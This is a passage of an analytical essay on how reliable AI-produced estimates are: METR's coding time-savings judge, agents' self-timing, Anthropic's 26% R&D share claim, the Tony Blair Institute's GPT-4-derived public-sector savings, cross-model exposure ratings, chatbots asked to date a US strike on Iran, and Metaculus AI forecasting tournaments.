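METR notes that this correlation is higher than those in Anthropic's ticket test, which were 0.67 for developers and 0.46 for Claude. But the ticket test compared estimates with logged times, whereas METR's 34 labels are themselves estimates, made by staff who had done the work with AI and were imagining how long it would have taken without it. The judge and the staff could easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

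If the judge is off by a factor of up to 3, a measured saving of 4 times could really be anywhere from 1.3 to 12 times. METR's author reasonably concludes only that the method can help distinguish savings of 1, 10 and 100 times.

The author also calls the factor a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, partly because the judge's estimates seem too high. Its estimate was longer than the human one in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also judged each transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when a user started again in a new session. Finally, it estimated the time a general engineer would need, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would have been quicker.

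At the end of a day, several staff members also said how many times faster they had worked with Claude Code. Every answer was below the judge's estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% interval.

A survey of Anthropic's own engineers and researchers also suggests a time saving well below the 80% that Claude estimated for its users. Anthropic reports that they used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive. If the other 40% took as long as before, Claude shortened the assisted work by about 56%. However, the people and tasks were different, and people can misjudge their own speed.

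The factor also covers only the part of the day that people spend with Claude Code. The author gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, a gain of 2.5 times. But if the even split describes the day before AI, the coding now takes one hour, the whole day's work takes five, and the gain is only 1.6 times. The factor is only a soft upper bound on the overall gain, because someone could in principle save even more time on other work, though the author doubts that METR's staff did.

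### Work that nobody would have done

The author's other main reason is task substitution, in which people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. One can still ask how long such a job would have taken by hand, but nobody would have spent that time without AI.

One staff member's sample contained eight pull requests (proposed code changes). About 3.5 of them were work the person would not have done without AI, and they made up roughly 47% of the sample's estimated time without AI. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened.

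Suppose somebody spends 2 hours with Claude Code on work that would have taken 10 hours by hand, a speedup of 5 times. If they wouldn't have done 47% of that work without AI, then AI replaced only 5.3 hours of work by hand. The extra work was worth less to them than the 4.7 hours it would have taken by hand, or they would have done it anyway. But it was presumably worth at least the time they spent on it, which is 0.9 hours if it also took 47% of the session. The real gain is then between (5.3 + 0.9) / 2 and (5.3 + 4.7) / 2, or between 3.1 and 5 times.

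The most extreme transcripts may include a lot of work that people wouldn't have done without AI. In one, a staff member typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes without AI, 196 times as long as the person spent. Someone working by hand might have looked at three or four of the tools and picked one.

Task substitution is also a problem for the growth figure. Only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's January sample were for work, while 19% were for coursework and 35% for personal use. The growth calculation appears to draw on all of them, so a student's essay could affect the estimate of how much time AI saves a professional writer. Even at work, a memo that nobody would have written without AI frees no time for anything else.

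### Agents predicting their own running time

Nobody can go back and measure how long a professional would have taken without AI. Researchers have instead asked models to predict how long a task would take them, then timed them doing it. This shows whether models can estimate measurable durations, but it does not directly test how well they estimate the time people would take.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested how well four models estimated the time they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a small program or a summary. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both often predicted the minutes a human might need for work that took them seconds. Two small open models typically guessed too low, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times. On six longer tasks that involved using tools, estimates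 were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

The models could usually identify which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. But when Garikaparthi picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder took less time, GPT-5 chose correctly in only two, evidently because it judged by how hard the tasks seemed. The differences in time were tiny, though, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1, so a model could fail this test and still rank tasks of very different lengths well.

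*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* covers newer models and much longer tasks. It tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on up to 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Fable's predictions were about 3 times too long, and Sol's were about 7 times too long. The errors were worst on short tasks, and some predictions for tasks of several hours were roughly accurate.

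In an earlier experiment from the same project, agents had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both models guessed around an hour and a half almost regardless of the program, and Claude's average was closer because its runs happened to take about that long on average. When one of Claude's runs took ten times as long as another, its prediction was typically only 1.7 times as long. On its runs under 25 minutes, Claude overestimated as badly as GPT-5.5.

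So an average can be accurate even when the individual estimates contain little information about their tasks. Claude's average estimate for human work in the November study, 84 minutes, is also close to an hour and a half. This may be a coincidence, since the model, question and tasks were different, but it is a reason to check whether the estimates rise and fall with the real times.

In another experiment, models estimated how long a task would take themselves or a human expert. Their estimates for the expert were typically three to four times as long. For LuaJIT, a program that runs code in the language Lua, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, about two years of full-time work. The models sometimes named the person who had first done the task, so this estimate may partly reflect what they had learned about the original project. Nobody timed any experts,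 so the estimates for them are unchecked.

Comparing a model's estimates of its own time and an expert's is also a poor way to measure how much faster the model is. If the estimate for the expert were right but the model's estimate for itself were three times the true value, an estimated speedup of 4 times would really be 12 times.

Agents were much better at saying how long a task had taken if they could see some record of the time. With access to a clock, they were almost always right. When the researchers rebuilt the transcripts, removing the timestamps roughly doubled the errors. In its prompt for estimating users' time, Anthropic tells Claude to consider the number of messages and realistic typing and reading speeds, but does not mention timestamps. Anyone with access to the timestamps would do better to use them, as METR did.

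Agents also copied each other's time estimates. In one multi-agent project, agents that had acknowledged another agent's estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases where they had not. A second model's estimate is therefore little use as a check if that model has seen the first one's answer.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a different kind of estimate, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. KSL attributed the claim to Anthropic in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, but did not mention there that Anthropic's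 models had supplied the ratings.

This figure is a share of work rather than a time savings factor, and it depends on how one divides research into tasks and what counts as leading them. Epoch AI, a research group, has published a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It calls the list a first attempt and has asked readers to point out missing tasks. Adding a task, or splitting one into three, could change an overall share even if nobody worked differently.

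Anthropic published the 26% figure before anyone outside the company had verified it. It said it would give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so that they could check measures such as this one.

An evaluator could compare the models' ratings with those of the staff who did the work, but staff ratings have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and judged that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

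Even an accurate 26% figure would not measure how much faster the research was going. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work that people would otherwise have done, and needed none of their time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). If Claude had instead led extra experiments that nobody would have run without it, its share could still be 26% while the rest of the research went no faster. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

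Anthropic has several interests in the estimate. A high figure helps it promote Claude to customers and investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. A high figure also supports the case that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for slowing AI progress, but it could bring stricter regulation. Anthropic was also the company being measured, and it built the models that did the rating and published the result, though none of this shows that anyone distorted the estimate.

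The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November and based on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

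These results are consistent with Claude leading a quarter of the research, but also with a much smaller or larger share, because METR measured how fast the models improved, not who did the work. METR is more independent than Anthropic's own models. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

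## The Tony Blair Institute's estimate of public-sector time savings

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, published *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* on 9 July 2024, days after the Labour Party returned to power. The paper estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time and eventually be worth £37 billion a year to the government after costs. To produce the estimate, the institute asked GPT-4 how much time AI could save on each task in a list of job tasks. Anthropic based its similar estimate, sixteen months later, on records of real conversations.

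### From a list of tasks to a fifth of working time

The estimate is based on exposure scores, which rate how much of a job task AI could do or speed up. Researchers average the scores of the tasks in an occupation to get a score for the occupation. The scores don't measure whether anybody is using AI for the work.

The institute took its tasks from O*NET, the American database that Anthropic also used. Two critical articles quote the report's account of its method: PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) and a blog post by the researcher Dallas Card, *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. A sequel that applied the same method to private companies, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), adds some detail. Together they give these steps:

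1. GPT-4 sorted each of 19,281 tasks by several features that the authors thought would determine whether AI could do it. In the sequel, these include ethical considerations and the setting in which people do the work.
2. The authors used the answers to write a second prompt, which told GPT-4 whether AI was likely to be able to do the task.
3. GPT-4 named the type of AI tool that could do the task, estimated the time it would save and judged whether it would be worth the cost.
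4. The authors averaged the savings within each occupation, weighting each task by its share of working time, and used the UK Labour Force Survey to combine the occupations.

They added the first two steps because GPT-4 had struggled with some sample tasks when they asked it without guidance.

The tools ranged from free chatbots to robots and medical scanners. The Institute left out the few tasks for which GPT-4 could not name a tool. In the sequel, it also ignored savings from expensive equipment in any occupation where the equipment would save less than 10% of working time, because few employers would find it worth buying.

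The July report concluded that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of all working time. If the tasks took equally long, AI would have to save about half the time on each task it helped with. The estimated savings varied widely by occupation. Card notes that they were small for ambulance staff and probation officers, among others, and large for secretaries. In the follow-up, the estimates ranged from almost nothing for motorcycle mechanics to nearly 60% for telemarketers.

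### From time to money and jobs

The public sector employed nearly 6 million people and paid them £240 billion in 2022–23, so a fifth of their time was worth about £48 billion. The institute then assumed that AI would not lead to job cuts in professions with severe staff shortages, such as nursing, medicine and science teaching. The 2.3 million workers in these professions would instead do less unpaid overtime. This lowered the saving to a sixth of all working time, or £41 billion a year. Subtracting long-run running costs of about £4 billion left £37 billion.

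| Part of the calculation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The tasks in each occupation | American database |
| Whether AI could help with a task, and how much time it would save | GPT-4 |
| Number of workers in each occupation, and the wage bill | UK surveys and official statistics |
| No job cuts in shortage professions | Authors' assumption |
| Full use of AI, after a rollout over about two parliamentary terms | Authors' scenario |
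| All the other time saved comes off the wage bill | One of two options the authors gave the government |
| Running costs of £4 billion a year | Authors' estimate |

The assumption about shortage professions means deeper job cuts elsewhere. According to the report, the government could shrink the workforce by around a sixth, or about a million people. If none of those cuts fall on the 2.3 million protected workers, the other 3.7 million would lose more than a quarter of their posts.

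The £37 billion also depends on the government using the saved hours to cut spending. As the report acknowledges, it could instead keep the staff and provide more services, but then the wage bill would not fall. In the sequel's most likely scenario, private firms turn only a quarter of the time saved into job cuts and use the rest to expand. If the public sector did the same, the £41 billion would fall to about £10 billion, or £6 billion after running costs, even if GPT-4's ratings stayed the same.

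### Why GPT-4, and what the institute checked

The institute said it used GPT-4 because having experts rate every task would make the analysis "intractable". At two minutes a task, one expert would need about 640 hours to rate the full list, or 16 weeks of full-time work. Asking several experts to rate each task would multiply the hours. But experts could have rated a random sample of a few hundred tasks in a few days, enough to estimate how much GPT-4's ratings differ from theirs on average.

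An extract from the full Tony Blair Institute report also describes earlier studies of this type as using ChatGPT as a form of "wisdom of the crowd", because the model learned from so many people's writing. A crowd's errors can cancel out, but on Fermi questions, repeated answers from one model mostly shared the same error.

After early criticism, the institute told PC Gamer that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It said it had "trained a version of ChatGPT" by giving it a rubric, a set of rules for deciding which tasks AI could do. Training normally means changing a model's internal parameters, which a rubric in a prompt does not do. In the sequel, the institute says it fine-tuned GPT-4, which would change those parameters, but it mostly describes improving the prompts.

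The institute refined the rubric on about 200 tasks, or 1% of the list, adjusting it until GPT-4's answers closely matched expert assessments and published studies. This helps guard against absurd ratings and makes the method more careful than the headlines suggested. But a rubric adjusted to fit 200 tasks will do well on those 200. To find out how well it works on the other 19,000, the institute would have needed to test it on separate tasks that weren't used in the adjustments, and it did not mention any in its reply to PC Gamer.

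The institute also said it had run several robustness checks on the final results. One compared them with an empirical study of tasks similar to those of management analysts and project managers. GPT-4's ratings implied time savings of 24.7% and 19.5% in these two occupations, which the institute considered very close to the study's results.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the study measured particular tasks, while the institute's figures cover all the work in these occupations. Their results should match only if AI saves about as much time on the rest of the job. Both occupations also consist largely of office work, so the comparison is little evidence about whether the ratings for police officers or hospital porters are accurate.

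### What the critics objected to

The technology site 404 Media published the best-known criticism, *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, the day after the launch. In it, Emily Bender, who directs the Computational Linguistics Laboratory at the University of Washington, said the researchers "might as well be shaking at Magic 8 ball", a toy that gives random answers to questions. She also rejected the idea that asking GPT-4 in two different ways could make its answers reliable, saying "no amount of remixing" would turn them into a sound empirical basis.

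The second point is stronger than the first. A Magic 8 ball would not consistently rate telemarketing as more exposed than motorcycle repair, and later studies found that models largely agree on which jobs are more exposed. But the institute needed to estimate how much time AI would save, not only which occupations are more exposed. Its first prompt gave GPT-4 no new information about how long any task takes with or without AI, so the second prompt could make the answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

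Card read the method section to see whether the mockery was unfair and found the approach about as weak as the critics had said. The report had criticised earlier work for relying on GPT-4, because such models are not deterministic and nobody can trace their sources, but then fed GPT-4's own answers back into GPT-4. Card says the process included no human estimates. The institute's reply about the 200 tasks answers part of that complaint, but GPT-4 still supplied the time savings for nearly all the others.

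Card also argues that experts might not have done much better, although most of the press coverage implied that the report would have been credible if people had rated the tasks. Some of the tasks are too vague for anyone to rate. For example, one O*NET task is to compile and analyse data on conditions such as drainage for environmental reports. Some kind of AI is almost certainly already used in that work, and better tools would change the task itself as well as how long it takes. An expert who says that AI would save 30% of the time has to guess what the new version of the task would be. Expert ratings would therefore be a useful comparison for GPT-4's, but they would not measure time saved.

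Card thinks researchers can keep using models in this way, but recommends that they validate the ratings extensively or combine them with other methods, and that they publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, ideally with the intermediate data. The institute prominently disclosed its use of GPT-4, but Card found too little detail to replicate the results. If the institute had released its 19,281 ratings, anyone could have checked the ones for their own job.

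Other critics questioned the institute's motives. *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* reports that Aaron Bastani, of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, pointed to more than $100 million in donations from Larry Ellison, the chair of Oracle, whose data centres could benefit if governments adopted AI widely. The donations are a reason to check the assumptions closely, but they are not evidence that the estimate is too high.

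### The figure in public argument

Blair presented the findings at the institute's Future of Britain conference and on BBC radio. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the new parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next, with the loss of about 1.15 million jobs over two decades. The article, in a magazine for civil servants, did not mention GPT-4. According to PC Gamer, several other outlets also left it out. ITPro's *Tony Blair thinks AI is a silver bullet for public sector efficiency* repeated the savings but put the job losses at 1.5 million, probably a copying error.

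On the radio, Blair said the institute estimated that AI could save 20% of public-sector time. He then said AI could automate 40% of tasks at the Department for Work and Pensions, a figure that came from separate work with an AI company. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) criticising the institute's estimate later said that Blair had claimed AI could do 40% of public-sector work, and that the claim came from ChatGPT. The report estimated that AI could *partly* automate just over 40% of tasks and save about 20% of time, so the column's figure was about double the report's estimate of the time saved.

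The institute told PC Gamer that Blair knew how its researchers had produced the figures and had said at the conference that predictions like these had "no definitive precision". Later reports of the estimate did not always include that caution. Nearly two years later, the New Statesman (2026) wrote that the institute had said AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and followed this with a claim by Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, that AI was "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Kyle's was a separate government figure, so its similarity to the institute's does not show that ministers relied on the institute's estimate or that either figure is right.

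The institute reused the method in a November 2024 sequel, which estimated that AI could save 23.8% of private-sector working time, equivalent to the annual output of 6 million workers. From this, the institute projected that AI would eventually displace between 1 and 3 million jobs and raise national income by 5% to 14% by 2050. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how quickly and effectively firms adopt AI, but an error in GPT-4's average rating would affect every scenario.

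### The Turing Institute's 41%

In June 2025, a second British estimate seemed to support the first. *Mapping the Potential* (Hashem, Bright and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, estimated that generative AI could support about 41% of public-sector working time. The Tony Blair Institute's figure is almost the same, but it refers to tasks rather than working time.

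BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (2025) explains that the researchers rated 91 work activities for how well they suited tools such as ChatGPT. They then used an Office for National Statistics survey to find how much time people spent on each activity. The survey was apparently the pilot that Nguyen (2025) describes, in which 1,915 public-sector workers kept online diaries over two 24-hour periods in February 2024.

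The diaries are a clear improvement on an American list of tasks, because they record what British public servants did and for how long. But they don't record how much faster anyone would have worked with AI. A UK government press release says that teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day planning lessons, and that AI could support up to 75% of that time. If AI supported 75 minutes of planning and cut that time by a third, the teacher would save 25 minutes, not 75. The same release describes the 41% as a share of tasks, not of time, which makes it look even more like the Tony Blair Institute's figure.

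The Turing estimate of 41% implies that AI would save a fifth of all working time only if it halved the time spent on everything it could support. That may be possible, but the estimate is not evidence for it.

A more detailed study, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026), covers only the Civil Service, which employs about one in ten public-sector workers. The researchers extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts published since 2018, then had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Weighted by salary, the work exposed to AI came to about £7.5 billion, or 36% of a £21.1 billion salary bill. The researchers state that this figure measures the work AI could technically do, not a saving.

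| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40% | Tony Blair Institute | Share of public-sector tasks that AI could partly automate |
| 20% | Tony Blair Institute | Share of public-sector working time that AI could save |
| 41% | Hashem and colleagues | Share of public-sector working time spent on activities that AI could support |
| 36% | Ledingham and colleagues | Share of Civil Service pay that goes on work AI could technically do |

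The job adverts also show a weakness in using O*NET's standard list of tasks, which is the same for everyone in an occupation. Ledingham and colleagues found that profession and grade together explained only 4% of the variation in exposure, while about 65% was between tasks within a single role. Two officials with the same title may therefore save very different amounts of time, and most jobs mix work that AI can do with work that it can't.

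This mixture makes it harder to turn saved time into job cuts. Ledingham and colleagues asked a language model to redesign 10,000 Civil Service roles around AI. In the redesigned roles, the share of time spent on administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6%, but the share spent on checking and assurance rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, mainly because people had to review the AI's output. These are a model's proposals, not changes any department has made, but they illustrate how new work could absorb the time AI saves.

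### Asking a different model

The Tony Blair Institute used only GPT-4, so its results do not show how much its headline estimate depended on the choice of model. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of model choice by giving the same questions about British jobs to nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company behind GLM.

The questions covered 44 general tasks, such as selling or solving problems, in each of 25 groups of occupations, which makes 1,100 combinations. Two of the models rated every combination five times and the other seven rated each once, for a total of 18,698 ratings after two failed requests. For each combination, the model gave the probability that a chatbot alone would cut the time by at least a quarter, and the probability that this would require other software or the ability to process images. The exposure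 score counts the second probability at half weight:

**score = P(chatbot alone is enough) + 0.5 × P(other tools or image processing needed)**

A task with probabilities of 40% and 30% scores 0.55. Henseke and colleagues then averaged the scores for each worker in a national survey, giving more weight to the tasks the worker described as important.

Given the same tasks and instructions, the models ranked jobs by exposure to AI in broadly similar order, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the share of jobs they rated as highly exposed varied widely. One model scored under 0.1% of British jobs above 0.5, while another scored 38% above it. In a labour force of 33 million, those shares amount to fewer than 33,000 people and about 12.5 million.

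The cut-off at 0.5 exaggerates the disagreement between models. Suppose each model's job scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model with an average score of 0.19 would put about 0.1% of jobs above 0.5, while a second model with an average of 0.47 would put 38% there. The second model's average is about two and a half times the first's, but its count of highly exposed jobs is several hundred times as high. Average scores are therefore safer to report than the number of jobs above a cut-off, though they also vary between models.

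*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) found closer agreement on a different question. It asked three models how feasible it would be to train AI to do each of 17,951 O*NET tasks through reinforcement learning. The main model's scores for whole occupations correlated at about 0.97 with those from each of the others. But one model's average was 33.1 out of 100, compared with 29.0 and 29.3 for the other two. Some of the agreement came from the easy decision of whether a task requires a body, as washing dishes does. Tasks that require one automatically scored zero, and the models agreed on this decision for at least 93% of tasks.

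Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also cite a less reassuring experiment by Yin and colleagues, who gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 an exposure rubric from an earlier OpenAI study.

| Study | Agreement between models | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henseke and colleagues: British jobs scoring above 0.5 | Rank correlation of 0.74–0.92 | Under 0.1% | 38% |
| Yin and colleagues: average exposure, from 0 to 1 | Same label on 57–73% of tasks | 0.14 | 0.51 |
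| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink: average score out of 100 | Correlation of about 0.97 with the main model | 29.0 | 33.1 |

If the Tony Blair Institute's estimates of time savings varied between models as little as the scores in the last row, another model might have given £47 billion instead of £41 billion. If they varied as much as the averages that Yin and colleagues found, and GPT-4 was at the high end, a model at the low end would have given about £11 billion. The institute's adjustments on 200 tasks should have narrowed this range by an unknown amount, because another model adjusted to fit the same tasks would probably have given answers closer to GPT-4's.

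Henseke and colleagues found that repeating the questions with the same model hardly changed the ranking, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to a different company's model. The institute therefore would not have found the problem by running the same model again, and someone who repeated its analysis with a newer OpenAI model could get a very different number.

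Averaging all nine models made the ranking more reliable, raising the usual measure of reliability from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96 for the panel. That measure reflects only how consistent the models are with each other. Henseke and colleagues also found that the scores helped predict workers' own reports of using AI, which supports the ranking, but they say they could not identify any error the models share.

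Henseke and colleagues found that the pay gap in Britain between more and less exposed occupations had narrowed since 2022, whichever model's scores they used. The narrowing had begun before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may not be the cause. Their result for job adverts depended on the model. After they allowed for changes in jobs that people can do from home, seven models' scores implied that adverts had shifted significantly towards exposed occupations, while the other two implied a small shift away. A researcher who had used only one model could have published either result without knowing that it depended on the choice of model.

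Exposure scores also go out of date as AI improves. The Tony Blair Institute described its main estimate as a snapshot of what AI could do in 2024. Today's models can do far more, so an estimate that was too high then might be too low now. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, accounted for this by having three models rate the same American tasks for four stages of AI, from the software that preceded chatbots to today's agents. Between early 2023 and early 2026, overall employment did not fall in occupations whose exposure rose more, compared with other occupations. But the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for each 12-point rise in exposure on a 100-point scale, mostly in office and customer service jobs.

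## Four chatbots asked for the date of a war

In February 2026, a newspaper asked four chatbots for the date of a war. Their estimates could be checked within three days, whereas it will take years to find out whether AI saves the British public sector a fifth of its time. One chatbot gave the right day, and people online took this as proof that AI had predicted the war.

### What each model answered

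The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, published the exercise on 25 February as a test of how AI models respond under pressure. President Trump had said on 19 February that he was giving Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal. American forces were gathering in the region, and negotiators were to meet in Geneva on 26 February. The newspaper asked Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to consider all factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran". It then pressed each to narrow its answer.

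| Model | First answer | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February again |
| ChatGPT | 1 March, with a danger period up to 6 March | 3 March |
| Gemini | No date, only a list of events that might trigger an attack | Evening of 4 March to evening of 6 March |
| Claude | Refused to name a date, then refused again | Early to mid-March, then 7 or 8 March |

Several of these dates match Trump's public deadline, and anyone following the news could have picked much the same days. Ten days from 19 February is 1 March, ChatGPT's first choice. Fifteen days is 6 March, when both ChatGPT's danger period and Gemini's window ended. Grok picked the Saturday after the Geneva talks, provided the talks produced no breakthrough.

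The United States and Israel began coordinated strikes on Saturday 28 February. Within minutes, according to the Jerusalem Post, people were claiming online that Grok had predicted the date. Al Bawaba's *Which AI app was able to predict exact date of Israel-US attack* (2026) repeated the claim the same day. Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026) reports that Musk reacted to it. Musk owns X, the social network that Grok is built into, which the Jerusalem Post suggests helped the story spread. Before the strikes, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran* (2026), had listed the exercise as an example of the risk of AI misinformation.

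### What the hit is worth

Together, the four models named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March. The ninth, 2 March, fell within ChatGPT's danger period.

Suppose the attack was certain to come on one of those nine days, each equally likely, and the models were only guessing. Grok, which gave a single date, had a 1 in 9 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of the four models named the right day was 8 in 9.

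People heard about Grok's answer because of the day the attack came. If it had come on 5 March, people would have credited Gemini with predicting the war, and if it had come on 7 March, they would have credited Claude. A success story was likely to appear whether or not any of the models could forecast, so it is very weak evidence that one of them could. If there had been no attack, the four wrong answers would probably have attracted little attention.

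This calculation may give Grok slightly too little credit. Grok chose the earliest date of the four, although a senior American official had told Reuters that not all the forces would be in place until mid-March. A second run, which reportedly used four AI agents at once, gave the same date, but this adds little evidence because two runs of one model can easily share an error, as the repeated answers to Fermi questions did.

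The prediction was also only partly right. Grok had forecast a limited American strike if the Geneva talks failed, but the attack was a joint operation with Israel. An Israeli defence official told Reuters that planners had spent months preparing it and had set the launch date weeks in advance. If so, the talks could still have stopped the attack, but they didn't determine its date, although Grok's reasoning implied that they would. The forecast also couldn't have been wrong if the talks had succeeded, because it covered only their failure.

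### Pressing for a date

Claude first answered that nobody could know the exact day and that any specific date would be made up. This gave the user an important fact, that public information was not enough to single out a day. Claude added that even the decision-makers did not know yet. That was probably wrong, given what the Israeli official later said, but Claude had no access to the planners' secret knowledge.

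A refusal is still less useful than a forecast that states its uncertainty. The user could have learned how likely an attack was and how that likelihood was spread over the coming weeks. Claude's next answer came closer to such a forecast. It gave odds of 40% to 45% for its leading scenario, a limited strike followed by a pause and more diplomatic pressure, and identified early to mid-March as the period of highest risk. After another prompt, it narrowed that period to the weekend of 7 and 8 March.

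That step made the answer much less likely to be right. Suppose there was a 60% chance of an attack between 1 and 15 March, with every day equally likely. Each day would then have a 4% chance, and the weekend would have 8%. Someone who saw only the final answer might think Claude had good reason to expect an attack that weekend, even though the answer would have a 92% chance of being wrong under this forecast.

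Asking a model to be more specific tells it that the user wants a date but gives it no new information about Iran. Similarly, asking "Are you sure?" was enough to change Claude's answers in the pricing experiment. The newspaper's opening question, which asked on exactly which day the US would attack, had a similar problem because it assumed that an attack would happen.

The later answers from Gemini and ChatGPT followed more pressing, but they also came from "deep research" runs, in which a model spends longer searching and reading. These runs may have found more reports, but they could still use only public information. ChatGPT's date moved from 1 March to 3 March, further from the real date. Gemini went from a list of possible triggers to a 48-hour window, and added that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night. Before the strikes began, The Jerusalem Post had pointed out that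 the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, although nothing in the real world had become clearer.

The newspaper reports no probability for any of the dates, so a reader can't tell whether Grok's answer meant a 10% or a 90% chance of an attack on 28 February, and can't score it properly as a forecast. Models' ranges for future quantities are often too narrow even when the prompt asks for a confidence level.

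### Building a track record

One right answer with odds of 1 in 9 could easily be luck. Two in a row would happen by luck once in 81 attempts, and three in a row once in 729, provided someone chose the model and the questions beforehand. Forecasting tournaments work on this principle, but with many more questions and with probabilities instead of single answers.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with each other and with people. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

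Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals did not answer. It then compared this bot team with the professionals on the 99 questions that both had answered. A bot that did well on the first set only by luck would have had no advantage on the second. The people who celebrated Grok's answer had no second set of questions. They picked Grok because of its correct answer, then offered that same answer as proof of its skill.

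On a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

**bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)**

If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 61%, the bots score about −20. A score of zero means both teams gave the outcome the same probability. The table shows the bots' average in each tournament that included professionals.

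| Tournament | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four tournaments, then almost closed the gap within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer figures. A lead of 0.26 points is about the difference between assigning the right outcome a probability of 50% and one of 50.1%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

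This statistical tie does not prove that the teams are equally good, and Metaculus warned readers not to mistake the spring result for a true tie. The margin of error that season ran from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to the bots leading by 2.37. The best individual forecasters were also still human, with four of the ten professionals outscoring every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Adding more bots to the team made it worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Averaging as many AI forecasts as possible may therefore work less well than using a few from bots with good records.

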